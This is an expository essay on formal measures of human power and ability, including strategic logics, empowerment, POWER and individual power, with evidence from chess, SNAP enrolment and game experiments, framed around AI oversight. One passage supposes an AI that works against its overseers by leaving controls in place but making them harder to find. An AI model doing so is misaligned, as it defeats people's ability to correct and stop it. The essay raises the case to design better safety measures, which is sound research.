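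In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate this with a banker who sets the code of a safe and a robber who doesn't know it. The rule "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on, counts as a strategy, so the robber is classed as able to open the safe. He can't follow this rule, because the safe looks the same to him whatever the code is. Most later versions of the logic therefore allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in states that the agent cannot tell apart.

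Even with this restriction, too many options count as power. Suppose the banker sets the code to 23087 and goes to lunch. "Type 23087, whatever happens" is a uniform strategy, and it works. The robber knows that some uniform strategy works, but he doesn't know which one.

Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004), in *Agents that Know How to Play*, separate knowing that one has a suitable strategy from knowing the strategy itself. Jamroga (2004), in *Using Multiple Models of Reality*, writes the possibilities as three formulas. Let [σ]φ mean that carrying out the uniform strategy σ guarantees the result φ, and let K mean "the agent knows that":

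$$\exists\sigma\,[\sigma]\varphi \qquad\qquad K\,\exists\sigma\,[\sigma]\varphi \qquad\qquad \exists\sigma\,K[\sigma]\varphi$$

In words, some strategy works; the agent knows that some strategy works; and there is a particular strategy that the agent knows will work. In this logic, an agent knows something if it is true in every state that she cannot tell apart from the real one. For the visitor, there are 10,000 such states, one for each code. In each state, some code opens the safe, so she knows that a working strategy exists, which philosophers call *de dicto* knowledge. But no single code opens the safe in all of them, so she lacks *de re* knowledge, which is knowing of a particular strategy that it works.

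Jamroga and Ågotnes add a still weaker kind of ability, in which the agent might happen to behave in a way that succeeds, even if no uniform strategy describes that behaviour. The table shows which of the four kinds of ability the visitor has if the owner picks the code at midnight and the visitor gets her one try in the morning.

| What ability requires | Open the safe, judged before midnight | Open the safe, judged in the morning | Leave it shut |
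|---|---|---|---|
| Some behaviour would succeed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some uniform strategy would succeed | No | Yes | Yes |
| She knows that such a strategy exists | No | Yes | Yes |
| She knows of a strategy that it would succeed | No | No | Yes |

A uniform strategy that is sure to open the safe exists only after midnight, because before then she would have to type the same digits whatever code the owner picks. If ability required only that such a strategy exists, she would become able to open the safe at midnight without learning anything. Jamroga and Ågotnes note that their robber, too, only has to wait a moment to "magically" get a strategy.

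The problem can arise with only two options. In a card game from Jamroga's thesis, ace beats king, king beats queen and queen beats ace. The player and the opponent get one card each, and the player may swap hers for the third. If she has the ace and the opponent has the king, she wins by keeping it. If the opponent has the queen, she wins by swapping, because the third card is the king. In every deal, one of her two moves wins, and she knows this. But she can't see the opponent's card, so she can't tell which move it is, and if every deal is equally likely, she wins only half the time.

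Probabilities give the same distinction a numerical form. Suppose the visitor considers all N codes equally likely, and let V(σ, c) be 1 if strategy σ opens a safe with code c and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\max_{\sigma}V(\sigma,c)=1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}V(\sigma,c)=\frac{1}{N}$$

On the left, the chooser learns the code before she picks a strategy, while on the right she has to pick first. Decision theorists call the difference between the two sides the expected value of perfect information. Expected values work better than the logic for measuring power, because the logic is all or nothing. A visitor who has narrowed the code down to two candidates has an even chance of opening the safe, even though she still has no strategy that she knows will work.

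Members of a group must also coordinate. Jamroga describes two players who each show one side of a coin and win if the sides match. Both know that two heads or two tails would win, but without talking to each other they may still fail to match. A measure that treats the pair as a single chooser assumes that they can coordinate. However, whoever carries out a plan need not be the one who worked it out. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to find a strategy, which its own staff then follow.

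### Strategies simple enough for a person

A person may also know a plan that works but find it too complicated to follow. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, in *Natural Strategic Ability*, count only strategies up to a chosen level of complexity. They write a strategy as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. A strategy's complexity is the total number of symbols in its conditions.

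Their main example is a badly programmed ticket machine with eleven states, in which pressing the wrong button at the wrong time can lead to an error. An ordinary strategy lists an action for each state. Five rules can replace that list: wait if you have paid, wait if you have the ticket, wait if there is an error, pay if you have selected a ticket, and otherwise select one. Each rule's condition takes one symbol, so the strategy's complexity is 5, and no simpler strategy works. To support this measure, Jamroga and colleagues cite experiments in which people often found concepts harder when their shortest logical formulas were longer. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020) applies the approach to elections, where a voter may want to check that the system registered and counted her vote correctly.

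A strategy can be simple even if the person doesn't know it will work. "Whatever happens, type 2308" is one rule with a complexity of 1, and if 2308 is the code, the visitor has the natural ability to open the safe. In *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (2019), the same three researchers let the conditions refer only to what the agent knows. But the strategy still only has to work from the agent's actual state, so the visitor still counts as able to open the safe. They call this "objective" ability and mention a "subjective" alternative, which excludes the visitor's lucky code because one strategy must work from every state that looks the same to the agent.

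The cut-off is another weak point. Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, ask why a ten-symbol recipe for getting a coffee should be acceptable when an eleven-symbol one is too complex. They propose considering a series of increasingly sophisticated machines and limiting how fast the work of choosing may grow along the series. This avoids an arbitrary number, but it doesn't show whether a particular customer can use a particular machine.

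One of their coffee machines gives a user sugar only if a certain Fibonacci number is odd. The strategy they describe calculates that number by a method whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the machine. But every third Fibonacci number is even and the rest are odd, so a user who notices the pattern only has to count. Under natural ability, a person is considered able to follow a short rule whether or not they would ever notice it. Even for software, finding a simple enough strategy is the practical bottleneck, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026).

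### The case for leaving knowledge out

There are good reasons to measure what the world permits a person to do, whether or not she knows she can do it. A lawyer who tells a client "you can appeal until Friday" is reporting something that was already true. If the client could appeal only once she knew about the option, the lawyer's sentence would have been false until the client heard it. So at least one ordinary sense of "can" does not depend on what the person knows.

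Teaching someone how to take an option is also much easier than creating a missing one. Someone can read the code out to the visitor in a few seconds, but nothing anyone tells her will get her out of the locked café. A measure that gives her no credit in either case does not show whether she needs information or a way out. Sometimes nobody knows who the person will be. An architect deciding where to put the doors, for example, has to consider what the building offers to anyone who might use it.

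The causal sense is too broad even for computer security, where it is appealing because designers would like to keep an intruder out however clever the intruder is. Some password would let the intruder in, so in the causal sense the intruder can always log in. Dima and Jamroga point out that researchers often consider only attackers with limited computing power when unconditional security is unattainable.

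The argument from curable ignorance also needs a limit. If ignorance never reduced a person's power, a beginner at the piano would already have the power to play a sonata, because she can press every key it requires and largely lacks only the knowledge of how to press them in the right order and at the right speed. Telling someone a code takes seconds, teaching her the piano takes years, and nobody can teach a cure that nobody has discovered. An undiscovered option may be worth preserving, but that doesn't give anyone the power to take it today.

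It is therefore useful to measure both what a person can do now and what the world permits, as long as the two are kept separate. The first is the better guide to her present power. The difference between them shows how much she could gain from information or training.

### Which kind of ability each measure counts

POWER counts the weakest kind of ability in the table, because a policy in an MDP can prescribe different actions in states that the person cannot tell apart. If the code is part of the state, the optimal policy is to type whichever code is right, a rule that the robber could not follow. POWER is therefore about the same before midnight as in the morning for a patient visitor.

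Open-loop empowerment is a little stricter, because the agent must fix the whole sequence of actions in advance. Before midnight, every code she might plan to type has the same tiny chance of being right, so her empowerment over whether the safe ends up open is only about 0.00005 bits. In the morning it is 1 bit. Empowerment counts strategies she could carry out, whether or not she knows they work. Hers therefore rises by nearly a full bit while she sleeps, which is the same odd result that the logic gives.

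AUP comes closer to requiring knowledge, because the AI usually knows how to take the options AUP counts, but AUP does not measure what the visitor knows. If a robot memorised the code and then burned the only written copy, its penalty would hardly change, although the visitor could no longer open the safe.

Suboptimal POWER and individual power are closer to Goldman's account because both depend on what the person would do if she had a given goal. The visitor's ignorance therefore lowers her score, unless the model of her behaviour assumes she knows the code.

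## How far do real people fall short of an ideal chooser?

The safe and the fork are invented examples, so their author can make the gap between a person and an ideal chooser as large as she likes. Measuring that gap in real people requires a record of what they chose in a situation where someone has worked out the best choice. Such situations are rare outside games.

### Chess endgames

Computers have solved every chess position with six or fewer pieces by working backwards from finished games. The results are stored in a tablebase, which gives the outcome of each position if both sides play perfectly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase to grade human moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. They left out lost positions,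 where no move can make the outcome worse. Their data contained 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by players in international tournaments.

A chess player has most of what the visitor at the safe lacked. She can see the whole board, knows every legal move and what it does, and knows what she wants. She mainly lacks computation, so her blunders show how far this one limit makes her fall short of an ideal chooser.

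Anderson and colleagues measured a position's difficulty by its "blunder potential", β, the fraction of legal moves that are blunders. Someone who moved at random would blunder with exactly this probability. Real players do much better, and a simple model roughly fits how much better. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, then

$$\text{blunder rate} = \frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

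The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. The formula then gives these blunder rates:

| Blunder potential | Random moves | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Small error rates add up over a game. A perfect player will always find ten sound moves in a row. An amateur whose errors are independent will do so about half the time if each position has a blunder potential of 0.5, and less than once in a hundred attempts if each has a blunder potential of 0.9.

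How often chess players blundered depended more on the difficulty of the position than on their skill. A player with an Elo rating of 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200. Yet adding 0.2 to a position's blunder potential raised amateurs' blunder rate more than a drop in rating from 1800 to 1200 did. Elite players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

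Time mattered even less, at least in the fast games that Anderson and colleagues used for this comparison, where each player had three minutes in total. The blunder rate rose steeply as the clock ran out but was nearly flat when more than ten seconds remained. Weak players with 5 to 8 seconds left blundered less in positions with a potential of 0.4 than strong players with most of a minute left did in positions with a potential of 0.8.

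The researchers also trained a program to predict blunders on a sample in which half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 55% of the time using only players' ratings, 53% using only the time left, and 75% using only measures of difficulty. Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty did not improve its accuracy. Skill still matters, because ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy when the researchers held the exact position fixed.

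In a few common positions, stronger players blundered *more* often than weaker ones. In every example that Anderson and colleagues show, the player had a won position and could not lose, so she had nothing to gain from giving up the win on purpose. They don't explain the pattern, but it means that a modeller can't assume a more skilled person is closer to the ideal in every situation.

For a player who wants to win, attainable utility is the same in every won position, however hard the win is to find. The amateur's chance of keeping the win on her next move ranges from over 99% at a potential of 0.1 to about 62% at 0.9. If a blunder left her with nothing, the earlier condition for ranking reversal would apply, and she would be better off in the easy position unless the hard one were worth at least 59% more to an ideal chooser.

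The tablebase is also a slightly less demanding benchmark than the one in POWER, because it is calculated for perfect play by both sides. An ideal chooser who knew how a fallible opponent would respond could set traps and win many drawn positions. The players would fall further short of that chooser.

### When the engine's ranking is wrong for people

For positions with more pieces, researchers must rely on engines, which play far better than any person but not perfectly. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, collected 1,661 opening positions that the engine Stockfish scores as level to within a tenth of a pawn. Players on the website Lichess had reached them 16.1 million times in one month. Park compared the results of those games with what the players' ratings predicted.

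Some of these level positions favoured White and others favoured Black. To check that this was not noise, Park split the accounts into two groups and tested whether a position's bias towards one side in the first group predicted its bias in the second. The slope, where 0 means no relation and 1 means full agreement, was 0.69 overall and 0.94 for the most popular positions. The side with the worse results also spent longer thinking.

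The typical tilt was about two percentage points of White's score, much smaller than the differences between endgame positions. One likely reason is that both players have many chances to err over a whole game, and their errors partly cancel out. People also choose their openings, so some of the tilt may come from players who know a particular line unusually well. Park does not claim that the positions themselves cause the tilt.

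A tilt between options that tie for the engine is not yet a reversal. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, looked for moves that help a person more than the engine's first choice does. An engine recommends the move with the highest Q-value, which assumes perfect play from then on. The researchers replaced that assumption with a prediction of how a person would play from then on:

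$$\text{engine: } \max_a Q^{*}(s,a) \qquad\qquad \text{alternative: } \max_a Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is a model of human play, trained on 256 million positions from Lichess, with the players' ratings as an input, to predict the moves and results of players at a given level. If an adviser may change only one of a player's moves, the second formula gives the best replacement by definition, because the player makes all the later moves herself.

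In simulations with few interventions, moves chosen in this way led to better results than Stockfish's moves at every skill level. The simulations somewhat favored the method, because both the advice and the simulated players came from models of human play. Narayanan and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with 20 people and 600 games. Their advice significantly improved the results of weak and middling players, and for strong players it worked as well as the engine's. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because the better a player is at following up a brilliant move, the less reason there is to offer her a simpler one.

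### A benefit that people did not claim

Unlike chess players, people in ordinary life may not know that an option exists, or may know but never get round to using it. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied one such option, the American food-stamp programme SNAP. An older household that qualifies gets an average of about $1,500 a year, or about 15% of its income. In 2012, only 42% of eligible older people were enrolled, compared with 83% of all eligible people.

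The researchers found about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania, aged 60 or over, who were not enrolled but probably qualified because they were already on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. They randomly divided these people into three equal groups. The first group got nothing. The second got a letter saying that they probably qualified, with a number to call, and later a reminder postcard. The third got nearly the same letter and postcard, but their number led to a charity whose staff helped them fill in the application and collect the documents.

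After nine months, 6% of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those who were also offered help. The letter nearly doubled enrolment without changing anyone's eligibility, so awareness and knowledge account for about 5 percentage points of enrolment. An ideal chooser would already have known about the programme, so attainable utility would have been the same with or without the letter. Leaving out the reminder postcard cut the letter's effect by about a fifth, so part of the problem was probably inattention.

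The help added a further 7 points. About 30% of people called in both groups, so the difference came from what happened after the call, not from the promise of help. Most of this looks like a failure of execution, where people who wanted the benefit didn't manage the paperwork. But help also makes applying less work, which would benefit an ideal chooser too, so not all 7 points should count as a human shortfall.

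The benchmark here is much less certain than a tablebase. Some people may have sensibly decided that the money was not worth the forms or the stigma, and about a quarter of applications failed in every group. The sample also excluded everyone already enrolled, so the 6% understates enrolment among eligible older people in general. Even so, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo conclude that the evidence is consistent with people underestimating what they would gain by applying.

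They estimate that needier people underestimate more. Those who enrolled because of the letter or the help were healthier and had higher incomes than those who enrolled unaided, and the 70% who never called looked needier than the callers. The shortfall was probably largest for the people who stood to gain most from the option, so a measure that ignores the shortfall would probably be least accurate for them.

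### First impressions of unfamiliar games

People can also do surprisingly well with little information. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented variations on noughts and crosses with different boards and rules. Nearly all of the 121 games in their set were new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player.

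The researchers could work out the result under perfect play for 78 of the games, and this result accounted for 62% of the variation in people's average estimates. So people could broadly tell which games favoured the first player without playing a round. This supports the measures, because people who can rank situations roughly as an ideal chooser does can pick the better ones.

The 62% may overstate individuals' insight into good play, because it describes an average over many people, which hides individual mistakes. Some of the agreement also needs no such insight, since simulated players who moved at random already accounted for 47% of the variation over all 121 games. On the other hand, participants had to say how a game was likely to end, and ordinary players don't play perfectly, so some of the participants' departures from the perfect-play result may have been correct.

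A much less capable simulated player matched people's estimates best. It looks only one move ahead, favors moves that help its own line or block the opponent's, and simulates about six games. This model accounted for 81% of the variation, about as much as the noise in the data allows, while a model that looks around five moves ahead accounted for only 65%. People seem to do well with very little computation, but a method like this will go wrong in games where the benefit of a good move appears only several moves later.

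### Do people look for empowerment?

If people try to keep their options open, that is some reason to think empowerment captures something they want. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues tested whether they do in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), using records from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to make new ones, up to 720 in all. Only about one in 75 possible combinations works. The game offers no reward except the new elements.

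Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help make. This is a count, not a channel capacity, though the two are related in a deterministic world. "Human" leads to 83 other elements and "alien" to just one, a UFO.

The average player tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 elements. Someone who knew the whole game would have had 162 after the same number of tries. Players lacked knowledge, since they couldn't learn from the rules that clay and life make a human. They weren't just guessing, though, because they did better than simulated players who combined elements at random.

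Players tended to choose combinations that promised many further elements. In a statistical model of their choices, empowerment had a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for trying elements they had seldom used. They were also more likely to keep playing after making an empowering element. But most combinations fail, and failed combinations provide no empowerment, so a player who only wanted combinations to succeed would show much of the same preference. When the researchers compared equally successful combinations, the weight of empowerment fell to 0.08, still clearly above zero.

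Players can't know the true number of elements that a combination will lead to, so the main analysis used neural networks to estimate it from the meanings of the words. The researchers then built two versions of a simpler game with identical rules, and removed the meanings from one by scrambling the pictures and giving the elements nonsense names such as "Vode". About a hundred people played each version. Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in the normal version, but the preference disappeared in the scrambled one (the estimate was −0.05). Players of the scrambled version found 28 elements on average, compared with 89 in the normal version. Much of that difference was because they gave up sooner, after 159 tries instead of 466.

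The two versions offered exactly the same possibilities, so an ideal chooser would score the same in both. The players pursued their best guess at empowerment, which is closer to what Wilson and colleagues call subjective empowerment. An assistant that gave people options they could not recognise would raise their score on the standard measure without giving them what these players were looking for.

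### An uneven shortfall

The shortfall varies widely across endgame positions and across groups eligible for SNAP. This variation is at least partly predictable, since blunder potential alone correctly predicted 73% of the moves in the balanced sample.

It is less clear how often this variation changes which option is best. The experiment by Narayanan and colleagues is the most direct evidence that it sometimes does, but it covers only one game. Park's small tilts suggest that many changes in the best option would make little difference, because the options involved are nearly equal.

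None of these experiments involved people trying to control an AI system, and the percentages won't apply to that case. A chess player has fixed rules, a visible board and an undisputed goal. Someone who oversees an AI system may not know what it is doing or which of her controls would stop it, so she may lack knowledge and awareness as well as computation. But she may also have colleagues, software and several days to decide, while the amateurs had three minutes for a whole game and no help. The flat part of their time curve shows that a minute is little better than ten seconds, but it isn't evidence about how much a week would help.

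SNAP is in some ways the closer comparison, because an appeal procedure or an off switch, like a SNAP benefit, is available whether or not anyone uses it. The experiment is a good reason to test whether people can find and operate such controls before counting them as human power. Its results can't be used to estimate what share of trained operators would fail, because trained operators differ from older people on low incomes in almost every relevant way.

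The other player may also affect how difficult a decision is. Anderson and colleagues ask, without answering, whether strong chess players steer their opponents into positions with a high blunder potential. An AI system working against its overseers could similarly leave all their controls in place but make the right one harder to find.

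## How can a measure take human limits into account?

If an AI system hides a control without removing it, empowerment, POWER and attainable utility all stay the same, because the ideal chooser still finds the control. For the score to fall, the measure has to describe the person: what she would do, what she believes, or how many plans she can keep in her head. Researchers have proposed measures of each kind, and the example of the visitor who has one try at the safe is a good test of them.

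### What the person would really do

Suboptimal POWER needs the smallest change to the mathematics. Turner and colleagues introduce a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. The value of that policy then replaces the optimal value in the definition of POWER:

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right)\right]$$

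Standard POWER is the special case in which pol returns an optimal policy for every goal.

For the visitor, pol returns "leave the safe alone" when she prefers it shut and "type a random code" when she prefers it open. Let p be her chance of opening the safe when she wants to. With the same uniform rewards as before, her suboptimal POWER is 1/2 + p/6, which is 2/3 if she knows the code and just over 1/2 if she doesn't. Unlike standard POWER, suboptimal POWER drops when a robot secretly resets the code and recovers when somebody tells her the new one.

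The definition leaves the modeller to find pol, which is the hard part. In the talk about the dozen soldiers, Turner suggests imagining a learning algorithm about as capable as a person, giving it the person's observations and a goal, and scoring the plan it produces. No such algorithm would come up with the strange twitches, so the person facing the soldiers would correctly get a low score. An audience member asked how anyone could tell which plans a human is able to find. Turner proposed limiting the algorithm's data or stopping its search after a while, but admitted to having no clean answer. Another audience member pointed out that a program trained to play one video game has no obvious place to insert a different goal. The same objection applies to people, since someone who wanted the safe open would be a slightly different person from the one being measured. Turner replied that the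 split between goal and algorithm is still a useful abstraction.

A smaller problem is that pol returns stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Suppose the visitor has unlimited tries. If she keeps track of the codes she has used, she needs about 5,000 tries on average. A stationary policy that picks codes at random may repeat failed codes, so it needs 10,000 on average. To fix this, the modeller has to add the list of used codes to the state.

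Turner has also used pol to define when an AI gets in people's way. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if a person with any one of those goals would do at least as well with the AI on as with it off:

$$V^{\text{pol}(R)}_R(\text{on}) \;\ge\; V^{\text{pol}(R)}_R(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } R \text{ in the set}$$

On both sides of the comparison, the person acts as she really would. The robot that resets the code fails this test because a visitor who wants the safe open succeeds every time without the robot, but only once in 10,000 times with it. If pol described an ideal chooser, the robot would pass. Far more dangerous machines might pass too, since a person with superhuman abilities could work around nearly anything.

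The test checks each goal separately, so nobody has to decide how much each goal counts. An AI that passes can't lower suboptimal POWER under any weighting of the goals in the set, whereas an AI that raises the average may still ruin people's chances of achieving some of them. Some goals have to be left out of the set, though, because switching on any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever does so. The comparison with "off" can also mislead, since an AI that causes a disaster passes if people were heading for an equally bad one anyway. Turner offers non-obstruction as a way to think about what people want from a controllable AI, not as a rule to program into one, because nobody can write down pol for a real person. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse non-obstruction alongside their own formal condition for systems that follow shutdown instructions.

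### What the person believes

Another option is to compute empowerment from what the agent believes its actions do. Wilson and colleagues contrast this subjective empowerment with the objective version, which uses the true probabilities. Salge and colleagues treat a value computed from the agent's own model as an approximation of its real empowerment, distorted by the model's errors. But a measure of what a person can do on purpose should reflect the gaps in that person's model.

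The visitor considers all 10,000 codes equally likely to open the safe, so her choice of code carries no information about the outcome, and her subjective empowerment is 0 bits. (It is 0.00005 bits if she can also leave the safe alone.) If somebody tells her the code, her subjective empowerment rises to 1 bit.

Wilson and colleagues show the same effect in their toy maze. An agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other an electric shock, and the agent can't leave a side once it enters. At first, left and right lead to the same gamble, so the agent effectively has two actions, or 1 bit. Once the cue has shown the agent where the cheese is, the three actions have three different predicted results, or 1.58 bits. An agent that picks a side without visiting the cue ends up with 0 bits.

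*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) also includes beliefs. It computes empowerment separately for every combination of a physical state and a belief, so two agents in the same place can score differently. The calculation is still open-loop, which can make the score too low. Suppose the code is on a slip of paper in a drawer. The visitor can open the safe whenever she likes by reading the slip and typing what is on it. But the open-loop calculation only considers fixed sequences like "read the slip, then type 2308". Given her present beliefs, each of those will almost certainly fail, so her score stays near zero until she has read the slip.

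False beliefs can also raise the score. A visitor who is certain that the code is 1234 believes that she can either open the safe or leave it shut, so her subjective empowerment is 1 bit. If she is wrong, she has no chance of opening it, and the score overstates what she can achieve.

It also still gives the chooser unlimited computation. Most people who pick up a Rubik's cube know exactly what each turn does, so their beliefs are accurate and their subjective and objective empowerment are equal. Any of the cube's 43 quintillion positions can be reached within 20 turns, so both are about 65 bits. Yet most of these people can't work out how to reach the position they want. Wilson and colleagues say that the ideal would be a "true" empowerment, covering what the agent can actually do, but they have no working definition of it.

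### How many plans a person can keep in mind

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv addressed a related problem with "impoverished empowerment", which allows the agent only a limited number of action sequences and keeps those that preserve the most empowerment. In a deterministic world, m sequences can lead to at most m outcomes, so the score can't exceed log₂ m bits. Someone who can keep thirty sequences in mind therefore has at most 4.9 bits of empowerment, even with the cube.

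The limit doesn't lower the safe's score, because the right code and any wrong one are enough for the full bit, and whoever selects that pair has to know the right code. A limit on the complexity of each plan, as in natural ability, has the same weakness. If the visitor instead starts with thirty codes picked at random, the right one is among them 0.3% of the time, and her expected score falls to 0.003 bits.

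A modeller could combine the two corrections, using the person's beliefs to set the probabilities and a short list of sequences to reflect her limited memory. The combined measure would still leave out slips, habits and plain bad choices.

### Counting the goals a person would attain

Heitzig and Potham deal with all of these limits at once by making the person's behaviour an input to their measure, individual power. The measure requires a human model, which describes how the person would act if she had a given goal.

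A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what she wants. The capability $C_g(s)$ is a discounted probability of getting there from state s:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and not in } g \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s′ is the next state. The average in the last line assumes that the person acts as the human model predicts for goal g, that the AI follows its own policy, and that other people act on whatever goals they might have. A computer can calculate the values by starting at the final states and working backwards. The formula resembles the one for optimal value, but it has no maximum, so it doesn't require anyone to choose perfectly.

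Individual power adds up the capabilities and converts the total to bits:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ (zeta), which is greater than 1, makes unreliable capabilities count for less. If a person is certain to attain any one of k goals she might have, and has no chance of attaining any other, her individual power is log₂ k, the same as her empowerment in a deterministic world with k outcomes.

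The table compares four visitors who differ only in what they think the code is. It sets ζ to 2, ignores the short delay, and takes "open" and "shut" as the only goals.

| | Knows the code | Has narrowed it to two | Has no idea | Is sure of a wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment, best two sequences (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subjective empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.00005 | 1 |
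| Individual power (bits) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.00000001 | 0 |
| POWER | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Suboptimal POWER | 2/3 | 7/12 | just over 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two entries of 0.32 agree by coincidence. Only individual power and suboptimal POWER score the last visitor correctly, and only if the modeller knows about her mistake, because a wrong model of the human gives wrong scores.

### What the axioms force

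Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms, so anyone who dislikes the formula can look for the axiom to reject. The axioms for the capability of attaining a single goal are fairly weak. For example, they require a goal already attained to score 1, a goal the person has no chance of reaching to score 0, and other scores to depend only on the possible scores one step later. Many formulas satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest, a discounted average, which they call a pragmatic choice.

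The axioms for combining goals constrain the score more. Under the first four, labels don't matter, a higher capability always means more power, goals that are equally attainable in two states don't affect the comparison of those states, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together, these four axioms imply that the score depends on a sum with one term for each goal.

The next axiom is a preference for reliability. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible prizes, and all four prizes are different. The second person can reach each of four goals half the time. With ζ = 1, both sums are 2, so both people have 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the second person's sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so the second person has 0 bits and the first still has 1.

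Another axiom says that delaying everything equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher, and this forces each term to be a power of the capability, $C^\zeta$. The last axiom says that power over unrelated matters adds up, which leads to the logarithm. If the visitor controls both a safe and a lamp, each combined goal, such as "safe open and lamp on", has a capability equal to the product of the two separate ones. The sum over combined goals then factorises:

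$$\sum_{g}\sum_{g'} \left(C_g\,C_{g'}\right)^{\zeta} = \left(\sum_g C_g^{\zeta}\right)\left(\sum_{g'} C_{g'}^{\zeta}\right)$$

A logarithm turns this product into a sum, so a visitor who fully controls both has 1 + 1 = 2 bits.

The rule that labels don't matter makes the score depend on how the modeller divides up the goals. If "be in the café" is one goal, the café counts once, but if each of its forty tables is a separate goal, it may count up to forty times. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem and suggest treating every state of the world model as a goal instead, but then the score depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

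The axioms don't fix ζ either; they require only that it exceed 1. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2, mainly for symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance picks one of the k outcomes whatever she does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They think the second value should be as far below zero as the first is above it, which happens only at ζ = 2. This argument uses no evidence about people, yet ζ strongly affects how an AI using the measure would treat them.

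### From the 2025 version to the 2026 version

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the measure. It uses the same sum of powers and logarithm, but calls the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" and justifies the exponent partly by how the AI should behave. The 2026 paper derives both from the axioms above.

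The bigger change is to the human model, which was built into the 2025 version. In that model, the person follows a habit with some probability and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational, meaning she picks better options more often than worse ones, with a parameter β that sets how reliably. She also expects the AI to take the worst action for her that it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they included this pessimism to encourage the AI to make commitments, not because it is realistic. In 2026 they dropped the worst-case assumption and moved the mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice to an appendix as an example. They now allow any description of how people act on their goals.

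The 2025 paper explains how commitments relate to power. Suppose a person has two buttons, and an AI plans to do task A after one and task B after the other but hasn't told her which is which. Her presses determine what happens, so her empowerment is 1 bit. But she can only guess, so she gets the task she wants half the time, and with ζ = 2 her individual power is log₂(2 × 1/4) = −1 bit. If the AI labels the buttons and she presses the right one reliably, her individual power is 1 bit. An AI that maximised individual power would therefore label the buttons, but one that maximised empowerment would have no reason to, since her empowerment is 1 bit either way.

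In the same example, if the AI does A without asking, she is sure to get A and can't get B, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Oddly, two unlabelled buttons therefore score lower than no buttons. This follows from the preference for reliability, and at ζ = 1 the two cases score the same.

The 2025 paper also reports a small gridworld experiment in which a robot learned to raise the power of a simulated human stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, though it had no information about which square the human wanted to reach.

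### How it compares with empowerment

For a single choice, with one goal for each outcome and ζ = 1, a fully rational person's individual power is provably at least as high as her empowerment. The proof relies on her being fully rational.

Let M(s) be the highest probability with which any action produces outcome s. A fully rational person who wants s takes that action, so her capability is M(s) and her individual power is log₂ of the sum of all the M(s). Call this sum Z. Dividing each M(s) by Z gives a probability distribution over outcomes, q(s). It is a standard fact that a channel's capacity is no higher than the following quantity, whatever distribution q one chooses:

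$$\mathfrak{E} \;\le\; \max_a \sum_s p(s|a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s|a)}{q(s)} \;\le\; \log_2 Z$$

The second step holds because p(s|a) is never larger than M(s), so the ratio inside the logarithm is never larger than Z.

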